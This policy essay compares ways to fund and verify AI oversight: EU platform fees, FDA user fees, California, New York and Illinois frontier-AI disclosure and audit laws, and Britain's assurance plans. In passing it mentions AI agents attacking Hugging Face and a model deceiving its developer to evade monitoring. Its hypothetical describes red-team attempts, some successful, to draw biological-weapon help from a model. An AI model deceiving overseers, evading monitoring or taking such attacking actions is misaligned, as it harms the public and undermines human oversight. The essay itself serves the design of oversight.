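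By the end of March 2026, eleven cases about the fees were pending, including the two appeals. Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had also sued, but every company had paid its latest fee on time. In May 2025 the Commission said it would propose a change to the fee rules by the end of June, according to *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change* (Newman, 2025). A year later, its estimate for 2027 still relied on the 2023 rules.

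An AI levy based on computing could easily have the same problem, since each developer might count its computing differently. Legislators could avoid some of this by specifying the counting method in the original law.

### Audits that platforms buy themselves

The fee pays only for public supervision. A separate DSA rule requires each of these platforms to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at its own expense, to check whether it obeys the law. This rule now also covers ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

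The rule has some good safeguards. The platform must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Auditors may not accept a fee that depends on the result, sell related services to the platform in the 12 months before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. If the verdict is not fully positive, the platform must say within a month what it will change or why it will not follow the auditor's advice. It must also publish the audit report.

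But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment, and the prospect of keeping a valuable client for ten years could make the auditor lenient.

Platforms published the first audits in late 2024, most of them done by large accountancy firms. Some auditors reached negative conclusions, but the reports were less useful on the hardest questions. Some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones that mattered most to the public. The law also uses broad terms such as "reasonable" and "effective" measures, and auditors often had to start from the platform's own interpretation of them. A platform with low standards could therefore do well in an audit without doing much to reduce harm.

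The levy could help here, because the fee rules let the Commission spend it on outside consultants who study a particular service, "including its audits". The Commission could pay a second team to repeat part of each audit, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This would be cheaper than replacing every private auditor with public staff.

### Fees with deadlines: American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges medical device makers an annual registration fee and fees for reviewing their products. In the 2025 fiscal year, applying for approval of a new high-risk device cost about $540,000. The usual fee for a device similar to one already on sale was about $24,000. Companies with sales of up to $100 million can pay reduced fees, and the smallest can submit their first high-risk application free.

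Congress introduced these fees in 2002, and in return the FDA agreed to targets for review speed. For devices similar to existing ones, it aims to decide 95% of cases within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. If the FDA misses the target, the company still has to wait for a decision, whereas under OpenAI's proposal for AI models the developer could go ahead without one.

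The targets did not guarantee faster reviews. In *Medical Devices: FDA Has Met Most Performance Goals but Device Reviews Are Taking Longer* (2012), GAO found that the average total review time for devices similar to existing ones rose from 100 days in 2005 to 161 in 2010. The FDA met most of its targets in those years, but the targets excluded the time companies spent answering its questions. An AI testing law should therefore require the regulator to measure total review time as well as its own share, or it could meet its deadlines by sending more questions.

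Deadlines may also affect safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn's *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) found that, under the FDA's similar arrangement for medicines, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need serious new warnings. FDA staff disputed the data, and the study could not prove that haste caused the problems. The finding is still a reason to be cautious about giving AI testers a short deadline.

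The greater threat to the FDA's independence comes from how it sets the fees. Every five years, it negotiates the amounts and the targets with industry groups before Congress votes on them. If Congress did not renew the fees, the FDA would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers, so it has a strong incentive to reach a deal the industry will support. DSA platforms have less influence. They get two weeks to comment on a provisional fee, and they cannot ask for faster or gentler supervision in return for paying it.

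Fees do not fully protect staff from politicians either. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed FDA device reviewers, including some whose jobs the fees supported, and within days asked many of them to return. Device makers had complained because they were paying for reviews and wanted them done. AI developers might defend a testing body if they could not sell a model without its approval, but they would have less reason to defend one that could only find fault with them.

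### A levy or general taxation

A levy gives a regulator a steadier income than a budget voted on each year. Congress has kept the American testing centre's budget almost flat, whereas the Commission can raise the DSA fee when it needs more staff. The fee is reserved for supervision, so it does not compete with other spending in the EU budget. It also seems fairer to charge companies for checks that their own products make necessary than to charge people who may never use those products.

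A regulator may go easy on the companies that fund it, which is the usual objection to charging them. The risk is much smaller with a compulsory levy than with an auditor's fee, because a company cannot take its money elsewhere after a bad report. But a levy on frontier developers would have only about five payers, while the DSA fee covered 25 services in mid-2026. If five developers paid equal shares and one left the market, the other four would each owe 25% more. A regulator in a small country might hesitate to order changes that could drive away a fifth of its income.

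Parliaments also have less control over money they do not vote on each year. A regulator that can charge its full costs has little reason to keep them down, and companies may be reluctant to complain about the bill to the body that inspects them. The DSA deals with this fairly well by requiring the Commission to publish its estimate each June, report its actual spending to the European Parliament and the member states each March, and return any surplus. The reports are detailed enough to show outsiders what it spent on staff, software and travel.

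Stein and colleagues recommend funding AI testing bodies and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. DSA supervision is already funded this way. In 2025 the EU budget paid €3.6 million for related work that the fee does not cover, such as general guidance and help with supervising smaller services. The tax-funded share should be larger for frontier AI. Taxes could pay for a permanent core of specialists, secure computers and research on open-weight models, some of which come from developers that a national regulator could not easily charge. The levy could pay for examining particular companies, which costs more as they release more models.

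Politicians might use the levy as an excuse to cut public funding. American law guards against this by barring the FDA from collecting device fees if Congress cuts its own funding for device work below a set level. This gives device makers a reason to lobby for public funding too, because without it they could face much longer waits.

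## American state laws: audit beside disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowing

A levy can pay for public staff who examine AI developers directly. California, New York and Illinois have so far relied on laws that cost the state less, which require large developers to publish their own safety rules and report serious incidents, with penalties for violations. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. A separate California law gives private auditors official recognition, but no developer has to hire one.

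### Three laws on disclosure

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first and served as a model for the other two.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
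| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | From 1 January 2028 |

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above the threshold must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the framework must describe the company's internal governance, its protection of unreleased model weights and its response to incidents, and the company must update it every year. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments.

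A large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum for a first violation is the same, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so bad publicity and private lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents.

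Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Before it adopted California's definition, New York had planned a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

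It is unclear whether that definition would have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked officials to consider adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to the definition (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the investigation. The RAISE Act does not require such a channel. Both states require a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models that a developer uses internally. California exempts these summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers' reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot compare them with what a company publishes.

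Nearly all this information comes from the developer. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify it and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in response to opposition. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a good reason not to write every safety measure into law, but a developer's account of its measures can still be checked even when those measures change quickly.

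### California's recognition of private auditors

The California legislature passed SB 813 on 30 August 2026, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the senator who wrote the bill. The state's Government Operations Agency originally had until January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations", but Newsom's executive order moved the deadline up to 1 May 2027.

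GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. A company, university, non-profit or individual may apply, and must describe its qualifications and the tests it proposes to use. The agency will consider whether applicants have expert staff, can assess an AI system's risks and are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation over problems such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cyber security.

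The developer may pay the auditor "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents the developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but the auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

Developers are already choosing their evaluators. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories, and that Anthropic then partnered with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation business. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to separate whoever pays for an evaluation from whoever carries it out. Some of them work for AI evaluation organisations that might gain from such a system, but the Gujarat experiment supports their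 argument.

The designation applies to the auditor and does not indicate whether a particular model is safe. SB 813 states that the designation is not an endorsement of any AI system, and the bill does not require anyone to undergo an audit. Its main legal effect is in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use a good audit as evidence that it took reasonable care, but would not get immunity. An audit that found a fault the developer then ignored would presumably help the plaintiff.

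Each designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding. The report does not have to include its audit findings.

A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may sell audits. From 2029, auditors must join a public register before auditing compliance with California's AI laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, which would have done more to discourage leniency.

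Auditors will pay registration fees. *AB 1405* (Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees from 50 auditors covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which is too much for many universities and small non-profits. The state would need to subsidise the register or charge larger firms more.

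### One false claim and six ways to catch it

Suppose a developer releases a model in all three states on 1 March 2028. The developer's transparency report says that specialists tried 200 times to get the model to help with a biological weapon, and that its safeguards blocked every attempt. But the specialists had tested an earlier version. When engineers repeated the attempts on the final version, 12 succeeded, and a manager left this out of the report.

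| Safeguard | What it could reveal | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | The 12 successes and the manager's decision | Before release |
| Disclosure | A mismatch between the claim and outsiders' own tests | Days or weeks after release |
| Insurance | Missing evidence for the claim | When the developer buys or renews cover |
| Illinois audit | Test records for the wrong version | Perhaps late 2028 |
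| Incident report | Harm that the model helped cause | Up to 15 days after the developer learns of it |
| Court claim | Internal messages showing who knew | Probably 2029 or later |

An engineer who saw the 12 successes has the best evidence before anyone else does. The engineer could use the company's anonymous channel in February or go to the attorney general. But whistleblowing depends on one person's willingness to risk a career, and SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks, so a contractor who noticed the same thing might not be covered.

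Disclosure puts the claim in writing, so the company cannot later deny making it. Once the model is public, outside researchers can attack its safeguards. If they succeed within hours, they have good reason to doubt the report, but they cannot tell whether the developer lied or its specialists missed the trick that worked.

The false claim is not itself a critical safety incident. If a user got instructions from the model and the police intervened before anyone was hurt, the developer might have nothing to report. Newsom's order says there have been several apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, so such a near miss is quite plausible. The developer could therefore end up reporting an incident only after the harm the safeguards were supposed to prevent.

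An auditor can ask for the test records even in a year when nobody has complained or been hurt. Comparing the version number in the records with that of the released model would expose the error. But if the developer released five models that year and the auditor checked the records of two chosen at random, the auditor would have a 40% chance of checking this one. The auditor would also need to get the records directly from the company's systems, because the manager could hand over a convincing but incomplete set.

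Testing the model again would be more reliable. Twelve successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 6%, so an auditor who made 50 similar attempts on the released model would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). But Illinois may not get this kind of audit. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes Illinois's requirement as a compliance audit with a published summary, which an auditor could do mainly by reading documents. California's laws would not require any audit.

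The attorney general could sue over the false statement, and a victim could sue for damages. In either case, a court can force the developer to hand over internal messages, which an auditor might never see. But both plaintiffs would need grounds for suspicion before suing, and a case could take years. If the developer had hired a recognised auditor who missed the problem, the auditor's clean report would count in the developer's favour.

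An insurer can act earlier, by requiring an audit before covering a developer or a business that relies on the developer's model. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI and founded the audit institute AVERI, told Fortune that insurers were "moving quickly" (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). One of them, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI. A developer has a strong incentive to be honest with its insurer, because lying on an application can void the policy. But an insurer mainly cares about losses it would have to pay. If it covers $100 million and a biological attack causes $10 billion in damage, it pays only 1% of the loss, so it has too little reason to investigate the worst risks.

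Of these safeguards, only the audit would regularly compare the claim with the company's records without waiting for a whistleblower, an insurance application or a victim. But it would work much better alongside the others. The published report gives the auditor a precise claim to check. A tip from the engineer would raise the chance of examining the right model from 40% to nearly 100%, and a record of past incidents would show which safeguards had failed before. Penalties give the developer a reason to act on the findings.

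Lawmakers could connect these safeguards cheaply by requiring developers to show their auditor every incident report, internal risk summary and whistleblower complaint, with names removed. California could do this without making the documents public. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents rated combining verification organisations with other mechanisms at least as highly for catching real harms as using verification organisations alone. These ratings are opinions, and nobody has yet measured which combination catches the most harms.

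### Whether California can verify what it is told

In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examine how California should implement SB 53. The law, they write, relies on companies to design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what the companies say. They conclude that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

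California has to decide early which companies the law covers, how much detail a framework needs and which incident reports to look at first. Singer and colleagues expect these choices to shape the state's approach for years. California, unlike New York, does not require large developers to register, so its officials must find them. This takes some investigation, because a private company may not publish its revenue or how much computing it used to train a model.

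Judging a framework or an incident report takes technical experts. Developers compete strongly for people who understand these laws. For example, since working on the study, one contributor has joined Anthropic and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Another contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

California may soon have far more to do. On 18 November, Newsom's office published recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let officials order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to enact most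 of these proposals.

Private verification organisations could do much of the testing. The state would still need enough experts to write the standards, repeat a sample of the tests and decide whether a shutdown was justified. Otherwise it would depend on auditors paid by the developers.

California may also need lawyers to defend its AI laws. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that a US Department of Justice task force is targeting them. President Trump also issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that overriding state laws generally takes an act of Congress.

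### Britain's plan for a private market

Britain has also looked for ways to make private auditors trustworthy, but has decided against officially recognizing firms for now. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in Britain, which employ about 12,500 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecasts that this contribution will reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI come down. Independent third-party firms are a fairly small part of this market.

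The government admits that the quality of what these companies sell is unclear. The roadmap cites research suggesting that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm. Some professional certificates exist, but none comes from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. Assurance firms mostly train their own auditors, because useful courses are scarce and expensive.

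The government considered three remedies:

- certifying or registering individual auditors
- certifying a particular process, such as a bias test
- accrediting whole firms

The government chose to begin with individual auditors. A consortium of professional and standards bodies will write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and list the information they should receive from clients. A separate £11 million fund will support new ways of checking highly capable systems. The government judged the market too immature for the other two remedies, partly because certifying a process could imply that experts agree on a method when they do not.

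The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, made a similar argument against California's two laws. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the group said the state was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

Britain is right that an official label can mislead people if nobody agrees on what a good audit involves. But qualified auditors can still file false reports, as Gujarat's audit teams did. California's approach is better in this respect because the agency will judge an organisation's finances and independence as well as its skills, and can withdraw the designation. Waiting for settled standards could also take a very long time, since auditors learn which methods work partly by using them.

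Neither country's plan gives private auditors a right of access. British firms told the government that clients often withhold information, sometimes for fear of exposing trade secrets. The roadmap proposes guidelines on what to share. California will assess whether an auditor is independent, but the developer can still decide what to show the auditor. Connecticut has gone further in one respect. Kalkar and colleagues report that it is launching a pilot in which up to five verification organisations will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state.

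### Box-ticking and false confidence

Certification could do harm if people become less careful because a product has passed a weak check, as the New York hiring tools did despite missing data. Apollo Research, which itself evaluates AI models, lists false confidence among the dangers of auditing in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*. It also warns of "safety washing", in which a company uses an audit mainly to look responsible, and of developers learning to pass the audit without making their systems safer.

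Supporters of audits have three main replies. One is to grade audits by how hard the auditor looked, as Brundage and colleagues propose to do with four assurance levels. In the example of the false claim, a low-level audit that relied on the manager's documents would probably miss the fault, but readers would at least know from its grade that the auditor had taken the company's word. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law has neither. Grades would be worth restoring, though they help only if buyers and insurers ask for more than the lowest one.

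A state could also check auditors' work by repeating a random part of each audit. California's agency will be able to remove a bad auditor, but it may not find one if it waits for complaints, as New York City did with hiring software. Repeat checks would catch more careless work, and the state could change its tests often enough to make them hard to train for. It would have to pay for this, probably through registration fees or a levy on developers.

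The cheapest response is to publish the reports. Illinois requires a public summary, while AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the company it audited. Developers have good reasons to remove some details, such as a working method for bypassing a safeguard, but an auditor can nearly always safely state what it examined and what it left out. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to apply only to a particular version of a system and particular uses, so that a company cannot present one good result as proof that all its products are safe. If Illinois required this in its summaries, anyone could see when an auditor had relied on tests of a different version from the one on sale.
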